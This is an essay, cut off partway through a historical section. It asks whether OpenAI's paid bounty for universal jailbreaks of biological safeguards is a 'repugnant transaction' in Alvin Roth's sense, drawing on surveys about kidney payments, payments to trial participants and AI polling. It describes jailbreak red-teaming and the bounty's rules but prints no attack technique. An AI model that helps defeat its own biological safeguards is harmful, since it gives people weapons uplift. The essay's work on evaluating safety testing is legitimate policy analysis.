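# Repugnance as a constraint on paying people to find dangerous AI capabilities

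## What makes a deal between willing parties repugnant?

OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 to any approved tester who can defeat the safeguards that keep its leading models from helping with dangerous biology. Testers apply, sign a nondisclosure agreement, and win the full sum if they find one method that beats the company's whole biological challenge.

Economists call a deal a repugnant transaction when willing parties want it and others, not obviously harmed by it, think it should not be allowed. OpenAI's offer to pay for ways past biological safeguards may be one. OpenAI wants to learn of a flaw before someone malicious does, and the tester wants the money or the credit. Other people may still feel that no company should put a price on such a flaw. Whether the offer qualifies depends on why they object to it.

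OpenAI wants to buy a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal one works across many forbidden questions. The offer is a form of bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and privately report a flaw. OpenAI runs a separate bounty for ordinary security flaws, and Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that exceptional critical findings can now earn that amount. Red-teaming is the wider practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the tools they already had. A whistleblower award is money paid to someone, usually an insider, whose report of wrongdoing leads to a penalty.

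### Disapproval as a constraint

The idea of a repugnant transaction comes from Alvin Roth, an economist who shared the 2012 Nobel prize for his work on market design, which means writing the rules by which people find each other and trade. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, Roth (2007) described how he and his colleagues repeatedly proposed arrangements that would leave the participants better off, and people rejected them as improper. In Boston, for instance, children got priority at a school that an older sibling already attended. One design would have let two children swap priorities when each preferred the other's school. Both would have gained and no money would have changed hands, but the city rejected the design because trading sibling priorities seemed inappropriate. Roth concluded that such distaste limits markets as firmly as technology or the need for efficiency and workable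 incentives.

His leading example is horsemeat. In 1998 Californians voted by 60 to 40 percent, with more than 4.6 million people in favor, to forbid its sale for human consumption. The law does not protect diners, since it sets no standards for slaughter or labeling. It does little to protect horses, because killing one remained legal in California unless the killer knew, or should have known, that a person would eat it, and pet food made from horse apparently stayed legal too. The market was closed because a majority did not want other people to eat horses.

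Roth compares repugnance to a technical barrier. In 2007, a reliable way to transplant pig kidneys into people could have ended the kidney shortage, and so could the repeal of laws against paying living donors. Nobody expected pig kidney transplants to arrive quickly just because they would save lives. Roth thought repeal was no more likely to come quickly for that reason, and he declined to guess which would come sooner. He complained that economists tend to respond to repugnance as if explaining the gains from trade clearly enough would remove it. If he is right, proof that bounties make AI models safer might not change some opponents' minds.

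A repugnant market needs enthusiasts as well as opponents, and the opponents need not feel disgust. In a 2026 interview with Thought Economics, Roth described disgust as a near-universal reaction that protects people from contamination. (Roth (2026) pointed out in *Markets, Morals and the Road Ahead* that the published transcript mixes live conversation with paraphrased passages of his book.) No law has to stop restaurants from selling a drink made from someone else's saliva, because nobody would order one. Horsemeat needed a law because some Californians wanted to eat it, as Stanford University's *What happens when markets collide with morality?* also points out. Peaceful Dumpling's *Ethics & Economics Of Repugnance* gives the example of cockroaches, which many people would find disgusting to eat, but which nobody campaigns to ban because demand is small and the dish raises no moral objection.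 A person could think that nobody should sell a line of text typed into a chatbot, even though the text causes no physical revulsion.

Roth next argues that people judge similar deals very differently, which makes repugnance hard to predict. In 1990 the United States let companies trade rights to pollute, with relatively little public controversy. A year later a World Bank memo drew fierce public criticism for suggesting that it would be efficient to locate polluting industries in poor countries, though both policies amount to moving pollution around. It is a crime for a supplier to give a purchasing agent a kickback, but an airline's loyalty scheme may give frequent-flier miles to an employee who books her own business trips. A proposed US government prediction market in terrorism-related events collapsed in 2003 under public denunciation, while general prediction markets thrived. Judgments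 also differ between countries. On the podcast in *Morality, money and markets*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Roth observed that Germany permits prostitution but not surrogacy or kidney exchange, while the United States broadly permits surrogacy and kidney exchange but not prostitution.

People accept ordinary bug bounties, but that is weak evidence that they will accept a bounty on biological jailbreaks. The law is also a weak guide to what people accept. Roth told Thought Economics that he and colleagues had surveyed people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States, and that large majorities in all four countries supported legalizing surrogacy and kidney exchange, whatever their own laws were. The absence of a ban on AI bounties therefore does not show that people accept them, nor would a ban show that most people hate them.

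Deals can also become more or less repugnant over time. Christians once widely condemned lending at interest, and most now accept it. Indentured servitude was once a common way for Europeans to pay for passage to America, but today nobody in the United States may sell themselves into it. "Change can be quite slow," Roth wrote in the working-paper version of the essay, but sometimes it is faster. The Harvard Faculty Club served horsemeat until 1985, thirteen years before the California vote, and a single court decision ended Massachusetts's ban on same-sex marriage.

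One participant in a discussion of Roth's draft, a member of a Chicago group on transplant ethics, said that almost everyone recoils for the first ten seconds after hearing of a market in organs. People who keep thinking about it then split, with some coming to accept the market and others still opposing it for deeper reasons than their first recoil. This is only one person's impression, but it is a good reason to be careful with instant reactions to any unfamiliar deal, including a bounty that someone has just read about in a headline.

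### What money adds

The Boston case involved no money, and neither does same-sex marriage, but often people object to the payment itself. Roth notes that loans, adoption and love are widely admired when people give them freely, but that many societies have condemned the paid version of each. In Massachusetts and California in 2007, a woman could legally donate her eggs for research or sell them for fertilization, but could not sell them for research.

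People may object to a deal because of the act itself, and would still object if the work were unpaid. Or they may object only to the payment, either because money is involved at all or because the sum seems too high or too low. The size of the sum alone can make a deal repugnant. After a natural disaster, people accept a shop that sells supplies at the old price and despise one that raises it.

Cash can change the meaning of an act. In the Thought Economics interview, Roth says this is partly because money lets people deal with strangers, while many of the things we value most belong to families and friendships. If parents handed their child a bill for room and board on her eighteenth birthday, the bill would change what the meals and bed had meant, even though they were the same as any other parents provide.

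People who object to an act sometimes attack the payment for it only because payment is the easiest part to stop, so a rule against paying can conceal an objection to the act itself. Roth points out that California's voters disliked people eating horses, even at home, but restaurants are easier to regulate than home kitchens.

Roth sorts concerns about payment itself into three classes and works through them using the case of paying kidney donors.

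*Objectification* is the fear that putting a price on something wrongly classes it as an impersonal object. Pope John Paul II praised organ donation but condemned organ sales on this ground, arguing that treating the body as an object of trade violates the dignity of the person. Economists usually reply that poorer workers already take more dangerous and less pleasant jobs for wages, and that most people do not think the wages diminish the workers' humanity. This reply has force, but it may justify too much, since Roth points out that most of the arguments for letting a person sell a kidney would also apply to selling an eye, an arm or a heart.

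*Coercion* is the fear that a large payment leaves poor people open to exploitation. In 2006 a group of transplant specialists proposed a fixed package of benefits for kidney donors that included $5,000 for pain and suffering. A critic replied in the same journal that a sum which would mean nothing to a chief executive could be several months' pay for someone on the minimum wage. In 2001 the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission had taken a similar position on medical experiments, where a review board may require researchers to pay subjects less if it worries that they may be poor. Roth remarks that he knows of no part of contract law that treats excessive pay as coercion. His 2026 book summary, *A Nobel Economist Explains Why Some Markets Make Us Uneasy*, calls the worry over-broad, since many people do jobs for money that they would not do otherwise. He does not dismiss it, though,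 and said in an interview for The New Bazaar's *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026) that there would be much less repugnance of this sort if there were no income inequality.

The *slippery slope* is the fear that paying for something tolerable will lead to something intolerable. If people can sell kidneys, perhaps lenders will one day accept them as collateral, or welfare offices will count a spare one as an asset. Roth links this to the economist Kaushik Basu's argument that legalizing a voluntary deal can worsen the terms for people who want no part of it. If employers could lawfully write sexual harassment into contracts, workers who refused such contracts would be worse off than they are under a ban. A related concern is crowding out, the weakening of a moral motive when someone offers payment for the same act. Roth treats crowding out as an empirical question that depends on how many gifts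 disappear and how much new supply the money brings.

### The definition in 2026

Roth's 2007 essay described outsiders' aversion to such deals and listed dozens of examples, but never strictly defined repugnance. Roth acknowledged that a milder word, such as "distasteful" or "unprofessional", would fit many of the examples better. In 2019 he admitted in The Conversation's *How economics can help save lives* that he had no perfect definition.

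Roth's 2026 book, *Moral Economics*, gives a tighter definition, quoted in a review he reposted (Roth 2026, *Moral Economics reviewed in American Journal of Transplantation*). All parties want the transaction, but others think for moral or religious reasons that it should not be allowed, even though they would never notice it unless they heard about it. Same-sex marriage fits well, because nobody can tell that a stranger is married without a ring or some other announcement. Roth has been looser in interviews. He told The New Bazaar that the objectors "aren't obviously directly harmed", and told SIEPR that they speak in moral terms and do not point to obvious negative externalities (costs that fall on outsiders). The difference between the two versions matters for AI because a deal that outsiders do not notice now may still put them at risk later.

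All of these definitions describe a pattern of approval and disapproval but leave open whether the disapproval is justified. Crooked Timber's *Roth and Satz on repugnant/noxious markets* (2012) contrasts this approach with that of the philosopher Debra Satz, who asks which reasons would justify blocking the markets she calls "noxious", meaning toxic to important human values.

The journalist Ryan Avent makes a different complaint in *What is repugnance and why does it matter?* (2026), where he compares repugnance to the interior walls of a house. An owner who wants an open floor may see no practical reason to keep them, but ought to find out what they hold up before knocking them down. Avent argues that shared beliefs guide behavior and sustain institutions, so a distaste with no visible victim may still serve a purpose. A norm against trading in ways to obtain weapons advice could work like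 this. Avent accepts that some norms support nothing, but his argument implies that an objection isn't empty just because no one can point to the harm.

### Repugnance or ordinary fear?

People who object to a deal over a biological jailbreak may well fear for their own safety, unlike those who objected to horsemeat. If the winning method leaked before OpenAI fixed the flaw, anyone who copied it could put forbidden questions to the model. This is third-party harm, damage that a deal may do to people outside it. The fear is plausible, since Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described five cases, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which scientists used its chatbot Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, pointed out that guardrails are hard to build when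 nobody knows how some AI systems will act.

OpenAI evidently considers working jailbreaks dangerous, or it would have no reason to pay people to find them. A worried critic can agree with the company about that and disagree only about whether a bounty reduces or increases the danger. Because that disagreement is about facts, calling the critic's objection "repugnance" would be a mistake, though a convenient one for the company.

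Murder for hire is at the opposite extreme from horsemeat. Roth told Thought Economics that it does not count as a repugnant transaction, because it is an assault on an unwilling victim. Most real cases fall between the two. Roth acknowledged in 2007 that limits on pornography, gambling and drugs rest on both moral revulsion and worry about effects on other people. He has since distinguished principled opposition, which does not depend on outcomes, from opposition based on expected harm, and he thinks most public debate shifts between the two without anyone noticing.

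Asking people for their reasons will not always settle this. Roth quotes one group of writers who suspected that the familiar arguments against kidney sales were attempts to justify a repugnance that came first. People can also use moral language to hide self-interest. Roth suggests that life insurers who call it distasteful for investors to buy dying people's policies may have their own profits in mind. It is more informative to change one feature of the deal and see whether the objection goes away. Three such changes are useful here. Each is based on Roth's work, though he does not present them as tests.

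If OpenAI withdrew the $50,000 and invited the same approved testers to work as volunteers, anyone who still objected would be objecting to the act itself, perhaps because they think nobody should hunt for ways past biological safeguards. People who dropped their objection would have been objecting to the payment, though they might disagree about what was wrong with the amount. Some might think $50,000 is too high because it could attract people who care only about the money, while others might think it is too low next to the $172,000 maximum for ordinary security flaws.

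We can test whether an objection to the deal is repugnance or a fear of third-party harm by supposing that the findings stay secret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) already places all prompts, model responses, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement. A critic who doubts that agreement will still fear a leak, so the test has to assume that nothing ever leaks. If the objection then disappears, it was a fear of third-party harm. If it survives, it looks much more like repugnance in the strict sense of *Moral Economics*, since no outsider could detect the deal or suffer from a leak. Secrecy may also create a new objection from people who think the public ought to know how easily the safeguards fail. Stricter secrecy would only strengthen their objection, because they want the findings made public.

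Changing who pays can show what an objection is about. Roth mentions a proposal to let only a single authorized government buyer purchase kidneys. A public agency could similarly pay the same tester the same $50,000 for the same jailbreak. If an objection disappears when the agency pays, it was about OpenAI's position as the company that sells the model, set the challenge, and decides at its own discretion whether a partial success earns anything. Life insurance laws reflect a similar concern about who stands to gain, since "insurable interest" rules limit who may collect on a death. If an objection remains when the payer changes but disappears when nobody is paid, it is about money from any source.

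The tests can interfere with each other. A critic who is worried about leaks, and who trusts a government laboratory but not OpenAI to keep secrets, will drop the objection when the laboratory becomes the payer. A test of whether the payer itself matters has to keep the risk of leaks the same in both versions of the deal.

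## When does payment make an act harder to accept?

Economists have run tests of this kind on other contested payments, changing one feature of a deal to see whether people still object. *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) surveyed 2,666 American adults about paying kidney donors, using a sample that matched the population in sex, age, race and education. Each respondent read about the kidney shortage and then about one of eight payment systems, picked at random. Under each system, a donor would get either $30,000 or $100,000, either in cash or in benefits such as tax credits and tuition vouchers, from either a public agency or the patient who received the kidney. Respondents then chose five times between that system and the existing unpaid one, as the assumed number of transplants rose from about 19,000 a year, roughly the actual figure, to 38,000, enough to meet the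 whole demand.

The researchers model each respondent's choice as U = Π + ρQ, where Q is the number of extra transplants, ρ is how much she values each one, and Π is how much she likes or dislikes the rules of the new system regardless of what it achieves. She supports the system when U is above zero. If she dislikes the rules but wants more transplants, Π is negative and ρ is positive, and she supports the system only once Q exceeds −Π/ρ, the number of extra transplants that would offset her moral objection.

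Across all eight systems, 57 percent of respondents supported paying donors even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70 percent did if it met all demand. Support was no lower for cash than for vouchers, or for $100,000 than for $30,000. About 1,330 people saw each amount, enough to detect a gap of roughly 5 points most of the time, but the study could have missed a smaller drop in support for the larger sum.

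Who paid mattered much more. When a public agency paid, support rose from 64 percent with no extra transplants to 77 percent when the system met all demand. When the patient paid, it rose from 49 to 63 percent. Since a 10-point increase in transplants added only about 2.6 points of support, a system in which patients paid would need to increase transplants by about 57 points more to get the same support as one in which a public agency paid. *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, by Elias, Lacetera and Macis, reports a similar pattern from an earlier experiment. The median respondent would accept payments by a public agency if they raised the kidney supply by 6 percentage points, but would accept private payments only if they raised it by 30.

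However, the 2019 comparison varied how kidneys were allocated as well as who paid. When the agency paid, kidneys went to patients according to medical urgency, tissue match and time on the waiting list. The survey was vague about who would get kidneys when patients paid, so respondents could reasonably assume that richer patients would get them first. The main reason people gave for opposing payment by patients was concern about fairness in who got the kidneys. They may not have minded patients paying if it had given them no advantage over other patients.

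Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2026), in *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, extend this idea to surrogacy and to price rises in emergencies. They argue that support for a contested market depends on the trade-offs people see between autonomy, fairness and efficiency, and on whether the rules can separate what the seller gets from who gets the good. An agency can pay a donor generously and still give the kidney to the sickest patient. But when a shop triples the price of generators after a hurricane, the higher price both rewards the shop and determines who goes without.

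OpenAI's biological bounty largely separates paying the tester from deciding who gets the jailbreak. The tester receives a fixed sum, and the nondisclosure agreement bars her from selling the jailbreak to anyone else. An open auction would combine the two, since the highest bidder would get the method. The 15-point penalty for private payment of kidney donors may not carry over to AI companies, because nobody loses a place on a waiting list when OpenAI buys a jailbreak. If people do prefer a public payer for AI testing, they probably have another reason, such as distrust of the company.

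The kidney averages also don't show that most respondents never changed their minds. About 46 percent favored payment at every level of transplants and 21 percent opposed it at every level. Only 18 percent moved from opposition to support as the number rose, and 4.5 percent moved the other way.

*Taboo Trade-offs*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, offers one explanation for fixed opposition. It argues that people run different relationships by different rules, such as sharing, deferring to rank or taking turns, and are offended when someone applies a market price where they think another rule belongs. If so, no number of extra transplants would persuade someone who thinks organs should be gifts to accept payment. The 21 percent fit this account, but Elias and colleagues note that such people may still value extra transplants and dislike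 the payment rules more. A large but finite objection would also produce five refusals in a row.

To see whether people would act on their answers, the researchers offered them an extra dollar for allowing a one-dollar donation to a foundation that supports paying donors. Of those who had opposed payment at every level, 21.4 percent agreed, compared with 42.9 percent of the other respondents. Most firm opponents therefore gave up a dollar rather than support the foundation. Conscience cannot explain every refusal, though, because a dollar is a small sum and more than half of the other respondents also turned it down.

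Half of the respondents also rated the systems on six moral questions, including whether they exploited donors and violated human dignity. Adding these ratings to a statistical model raised the share of variation in support that it explained from 5 to 30 percent. The link is strong, but its direction is unclear, because people who already disliked a system may have been more inclined to call it unfair.

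### Can a payment be too high?

The size of the payment made little difference to the kidney respondents, but it greatly worries regulators of medical research. As Ambuehl (2024) notes in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, laws around the world limit what people may receive for joining a study, donating eggs or carrying another couple's child. A key reason is the fear of undue inducement, in which money distorts people's judgment.

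Ambuehl, Niederle and Roth (2015), in *More Money, More Problems?*, asked whether ordinary people share this worry. They recruited 1,445 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and asked them to imagine sitting on an ethics committee. The committee had to decide whether to let an institute test an Ebola vaccine for side effects in women. Taking part would require 40 hours, carry a low but nonzero risk, and pay $50, $1,000 or $10,000. Each respondent judged one randomly chosen amount, then the other two, and finally rated all three side by side.

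Based on these final ratings, the researchers labeled respondents "economists" if they thought $10,000 more ethical than $1,000, and "ethicists" if they thought the reverse. Among respondents who saw no arguments about payment, 57 percent were economists, 14 percent were ethicists, and 29 percent rated the two sums equally. The other 55 percent of respondents first read an argument that payment might draw in people who do not fully understand the study, and that a decision made for a substantial sum might not be truly voluntary. In that group, only 34 percent were economists, and 27 percent were ethicists.

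A few sentences of argument thus cut the share of economists by 23 points. Many people seem to have had no settled view on high pay until someone suggested an objection, and the same could be true of AI bounties. If so, the first newspaper story about a bounty might affect opinion more than the size of the prize.

Ninety-four percent of the economists and 66 percent of the ethicists thought some form of payment was more ethical than pure volunteering. The groups disagreed mainly about the amount, so most of the ethicists were objecting to a very large payment rather than to payment itself.

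The two groups also disagreed about whether the participants gained. Economic theory normally assumes that an extra option cannot make people worse off, because they can always decline it. The ethicists doubted this when the pay reached $10,000. They thought that at this level, compared with $1,000, participants would be more likely to regret enrolling, more people would have been better off never seeing the offer, and accepting it was less voluntary. The economists expected the opposite on all three points. A repugnant transaction needs willing parties, but observers can accept that a participant is willing and still doubt that the deal is good for her.

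Ambuehl and colleagues sketch a model of how such doubts could arise. An observer who is richer than the seller correctly predicts that the seller will take the money, but judges the result partly by how much the money would matter to the observer. To represent this judgment, the model replaces the seller's wealth, m_s, with a mixture, ρm_s + (1 − ρ)m_o, where m_o is the observer's wealth and ρ (a different quantity from the one in the kidney model) is between zero and one. Because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, the observer thinks that a seller who is only just willing to accept has given up her health for too little.

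In this model, a higher payment has opposing effects. It makes the deal look better for women who would have enrolled anyway, because they get more for the same risk, and it attracts richer women, whose choices worry the observer less. But it also attracts women who care more about their health, and the observer thinks they have made a bad trade. The net effect can rise and then fall as the payment grows, which is the pattern in the ethicists' answers. The model also predicts more concern about poor sellers and less about payment in kind, as when two families exchange kidneys.

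Little of this applies directly to an approved tester looking for jailbreaks. She risks mainly her time, so in this model a larger prize for the same work should usually look more ethical. Ambuehl and colleagues also restricted their study to deals that do no material harm to outsiders. If people think $50,000 is too much for a biological jailbreak, they may worry about who else the money will attract or what happens to the finding, and the vaccine study cannot measure either concern.

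### Principled resistance to AI

Some people might object to a jailbreak bounty because they dislike anything to do with AI. *Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025) separates two kinds of resistance to AI in American jobs. Some people doubt that AI can do the work well, and should accept it as it improves. Others think using AI for the work is wrong however well it performs.

Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 US adults, each of whom rated 10 jobs drawn from a list of 940. Respondents first said whether AI should do each job's main tasks given its current abilities, then answered again imagining that AI did those tasks better than people and much more cheaply. A majority supported automation in 30 percent of occupations at current abilities and in 58 percent in the second scenario.

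To identify objections of principle, the researchers asked seven further questions about each job, including whether it should stay closed to machines "no matter how advanced AI becomes". They averaged the answers into a repugnance score from 1 to 7. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), a job counted as morally repugnant to automate only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for its average score lay above 4, the neutral midpoint. About 12 percent of occupations met this standard. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86, while file clerks scored 2.17.

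The 12 percent figure depends heavily on that rule. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings on average, so the confidence interval for each was probably wide, and a job that many people found mildly repugnant could easily end up in the ambivalent category. Roughly 30 percent of occupations seem to have been neither off-limits on principle nor acceptable to a majority in the second scenario. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* also describes "moral friction zones", where AI could do the work but people reject it, with school psychologists and fraud examiners as examples.

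*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covers two studies of four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. These results seem to conflict with Friis and Riley's in *Performance or Principle*, but the difference may come from what the researchers counted. Friis and Riley counted occupations in which a majority came to accept AI, which can happen even when a minority still objects.

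Opinion about a use of AI may also depend on the exact task. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which uses of AI they found acceptable, and found that people judged individual tasks more than whole jobs. One academic would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. People might see a jailbreak bounty as both risky and beneficial, and it is hard to guess which would affect their opinion more.

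### What polls can and can't tell us

Polls about AI in general show a lot of unease. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported on a September poll of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and 8 percent said too slowly. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one.

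Roser also found that wording matters. When the pollster Pew offered a middle answer, 37 percent of people chose it, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34 percent chose more good. In a later Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

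None of this measures opposition to paying testers, because two people who would both tell AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast could disagree about the payments. Someone who fears that AI could kill everyone may be glad to see people paid well to look for its dangers. Someone else who is just as afraid may think that companies should stop building such models instead of paying strangers to attack them.

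Polls on safety testing come closer, and they mostly find strong support. In a Gallup survey, 72 percent of Americans said that independent experts should conduct safety tests. In Verasight's survey of 1,690 US adults, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely voters, which described federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, the wording closest to testing for weapons risks.

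Support for testing does not imply support for bounties. In a June questionnaire, the AI Policy Institute (2026) described government experts testing before release whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. A voter could welcome testing by these salaried experts but dislike offering an outsider a $50,000 prize.

The Verasight poll also gives some reason to expect that secrecy and who pays would affect how acceptable people find a bounty. In the poll, 89 percent wanted companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, while OpenAI's bounty keeps findings under a nondisclosure agreement. A company could still disclose that a safeguard failed without publishing the method. In the same poll, 43 percent thought that regulations drafted by the industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they mainly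 protect the public. People that suspicious of companies might prefer a public agency to run the bounty.

### How to test opinion on paid jailbreaks

A direct test would use vignettes, short stories that differ only in the features being studied. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a related experiment in May. They planned to ask each of roughly 1,500 US adults how large an improvement they would need before accepting autonomous weapons or AI judges, with or without human oversight. Their experiment concerns whether AI should make decisions, but a similar design would work for paid testing.

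In the basic story, an approved tester spends 40 hours looking for ways past an AI model's biological safeguards and privately reports whatever she finds. The story has eight versions, which vary whether she volunteers or can win $50,000, whether the findings are certain to stay secret or might leak, and whether an AI company or a public agency runs the scheme and pays any prize. Respondents would say whether the arrangement should be allowed, since a person can find a deal distasteful without wanting anyone to stop it. Comparing their answers across versions would separate objections to the act, the payment and the payer from fear of harm to third parties.

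Each respondent should see only one version of the story, because seeing several can change their answers. When Ambuehl and colleagues compared different people's first answers, the economists in their study thought that $10,000 made the choice more voluntary than $1,000 did. But when the same people judged several amounts in turn, even the economists thought that very high pay made it less voluntary. The story should also leave out arguments for and against, or include the same ones for everyone.

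Respondents may not believe that the secret is safe, so a later question should ask how likely they think a leak is. The researcher should report how much the guarantee changed these beliefs rather than discard respondents who doubt it. Those respondents are probably more suspicious to begin with, so dropping them from only one group would bias the comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

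The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that support is near 50 percent and the researcher wants to detect a 5-point difference between two groups. The usual standard is 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that really exists, at 5 percent significance, meaning a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

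n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the level of support, d is the difference, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, the answer is about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 for one comparison. Chan and Kurtis planned 375 people in each of their four groups, which would reliably detect a gap between two groups of only about 10 points or more.

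A researcher who wants to compare any two of the eight versions needs 1,570 people for each version, or 12,560 in all. Estimating only the average effect of payment across the other conditions takes 3,140 people in total, because half of them see a paid version and half an unpaid one. But that average could mislead, because payment might be harmless when secrecy is certain and unpopular when a leak is possible. Detecting a 5-point difference between those two effects takes the full 12,560.

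These figures assume simple random samples. A simple random sample the size of AP-NORC's, 2,140 people, would have a margin of error of about 2.1 points. AP-NORC reported 2.9, probably because it weights its answers to match the population. Similar weighting would nearly double the number of people needed, to roughly 2,900 per group. But if support for paid testing were as high as the 89 percent in the Verasight poll, detecting a drop to 84 percent would take only about 730 people per group, before allowing for weighting.

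Adding a smaller prize, such as $1,000, would show whether people mind the amount or any payment at all, but it would raise the number of versions to 12 and the unweighted sample to 18,840. If the budget is limited, it would make sense to move the choice of payer into a separate study. If the payer matters as much as it did for kidneys, about 15 points, then about 175 people per group would be enough to detect the effect.

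## What happened when people were paid to find dangerous things before AI?

Four schemes from outside AI give some idea of whether a real payment scheme would survive people's reaction to it, which a survey can't show. The US government planned a market in forecasts of Middle Eastern turmoil, and the US aid agency funded a hunt for unknown viruses, but both schemes collapsed. Software companies began paying hackers for security flaws, and medical researchers paid volunteers whom they then infected on purpose, and both practices survived.

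### A market in forecasts of terrorism

The Policy Analysis Market was a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Traders would have bought and sold contracts on events in eight Middle Eastern countries, and analysts would have read the prices as forecasts. DARPA hired Net Exchange, a small company in San Diego, to set up the market. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, helped design it.

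Each contract would pay $1 if an event happened and nothing if it did not. Someone who thought a government had a 30 percent chance of falling would expect to profit by buying below 30 cents or selling above it. Such trades push the price toward what traders collectively believe, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a probability of about 30 percent. *Pentagon kills ‘terror futures market’* (Schoen, 2003) listed the five subjects of the contracts: military preparedness, civil stability, economic health, US military involvement and US investment. Traders could also combine events. Charles Polk, Net Exchange's president, gave the example of asking for a price on Syrian civil stability if US involvement increased. An official could compare that with the price if involvement stayed the same to learn what effect traders expected the increase to have.

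Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, studied the project's website for a couple of weeks, then denounced the market at a press conference days before traders could register. Wyden called the project "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" (*Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, 2003). In a letter to the Pentagon, they called the spending "as wasteful as it is repugnant", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trading on the Future of Terror* (2003). The website had used the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan as examples, and Dorgan asked how Americans would feel if another country took bets on the murder of their politicians.

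Some of the opposition was repugnance in the strict sense. Wyden doubted that markets could predict attacks, but said that arguing about the evidence missed the point because betting on terrorism was morally wrong. He objected to the payment rather than to gathering the information, since he also said that anyone with inside information about an attack should call the FBI instead of buying contracts.

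The senators also feared harm to third parties. Terrorists might trade anonymously to mislead the authorities, or bet on an attack they were planning and use the winnings to pay for more. Schoen reported that Tom Daschle, the Senate's Democratic leader, called the market "an incentive actually to commit acts of terrorism". The sums in the planned trial were too small for that. It would have given $100 each to 100 experts from universities and think tanks. At Wyden's illustrative price of 5 cents a contract, $100 buys 2,000 contracts and returns at most $2,000. But the designers hoped to expand to 10,000 traders, perhaps with larger stakes. The senators said they were relying on the website alone, and all they saw there was that anyone could pick a user name and put money down.

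Polk replied that this "isn't really a terrorism market", and that terrorists who bet on their own attack would push up the price, which would give a warning. DARPA said markets often beat expert opinion, but it admitted to the Los Angeles Times that it did not know whether adversaries could manipulate this one. It also did not know whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks. A trader who correctly foresaw a bombing would lose her stake if the police stopped it.

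The program ended before any of these replies could affect it. The day after the press conference, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee announced that he and the program's director had agreed to stop it. Nobody had yet made a trade. John Poindexter, the retired admiral whose office ran the project, resigned within weeks.

Hanson later argued that the market was mainly meant to forecast broad trends in each country, and that the press and the senators had mistaken a few lurid examples on sample screens for its purpose. He also reviewed several hundred press articles about the project and found that the better-informed ones tended to be more favorable. He was judging coverage of his own work, and reporters who already liked the idea may have tried harder to understand it. Still, his finding fits the vaccine survey by Ambuehl and colleagues, in which a few sentences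 of argument shifted many people's opinions.

But the distaste for this kind of contract has lasted, and lawmakers have written it into law. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that since 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, has had the power to block contracts involving terrorism, assassination or war. Other prediction markets have grown rapidly, with regulated exchanges listing about 1,600 new event contracts in 2025, up from about five a year between 2006 and 2020. The commission has now approved a rule under which it judges contracts one by one, but according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, it still expects to find nearly all contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war contrary to the public interest.

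### Paying hackers for flaws

Software companies took much longer to decide what they thought of paying hackers. Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered $500 for a bug in 1995, but few others followed. In 2006 the security company iDefense, which bought flaws from anonymous researchers, offered a $10,000 bonus for any flaw in a Microsoft product that Microsoft later rated critical. Microsoft replied that "offering compensation for vulnerability information" was not the best way for researchers to protect customers (Naraine 2006, *Microsoft Frowns on iDefense Hacking Challenge*). Peter Mell, who managed the US government's database of software flaws, complained that a third party was unfairly directing hackers at one company and warned that large bounties would push up prices on the underground market.

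Michael Sutton, director of iDefense Labs, was unmoved. "The only model that makes no sense to me is the altruistic model," he told Naraine, since software makers profited from the information but would not pay for it. He also pointed out that Microsoft offered $250,000 for help catching the author of a virus but nothing for information that could stop the virus from spreading.

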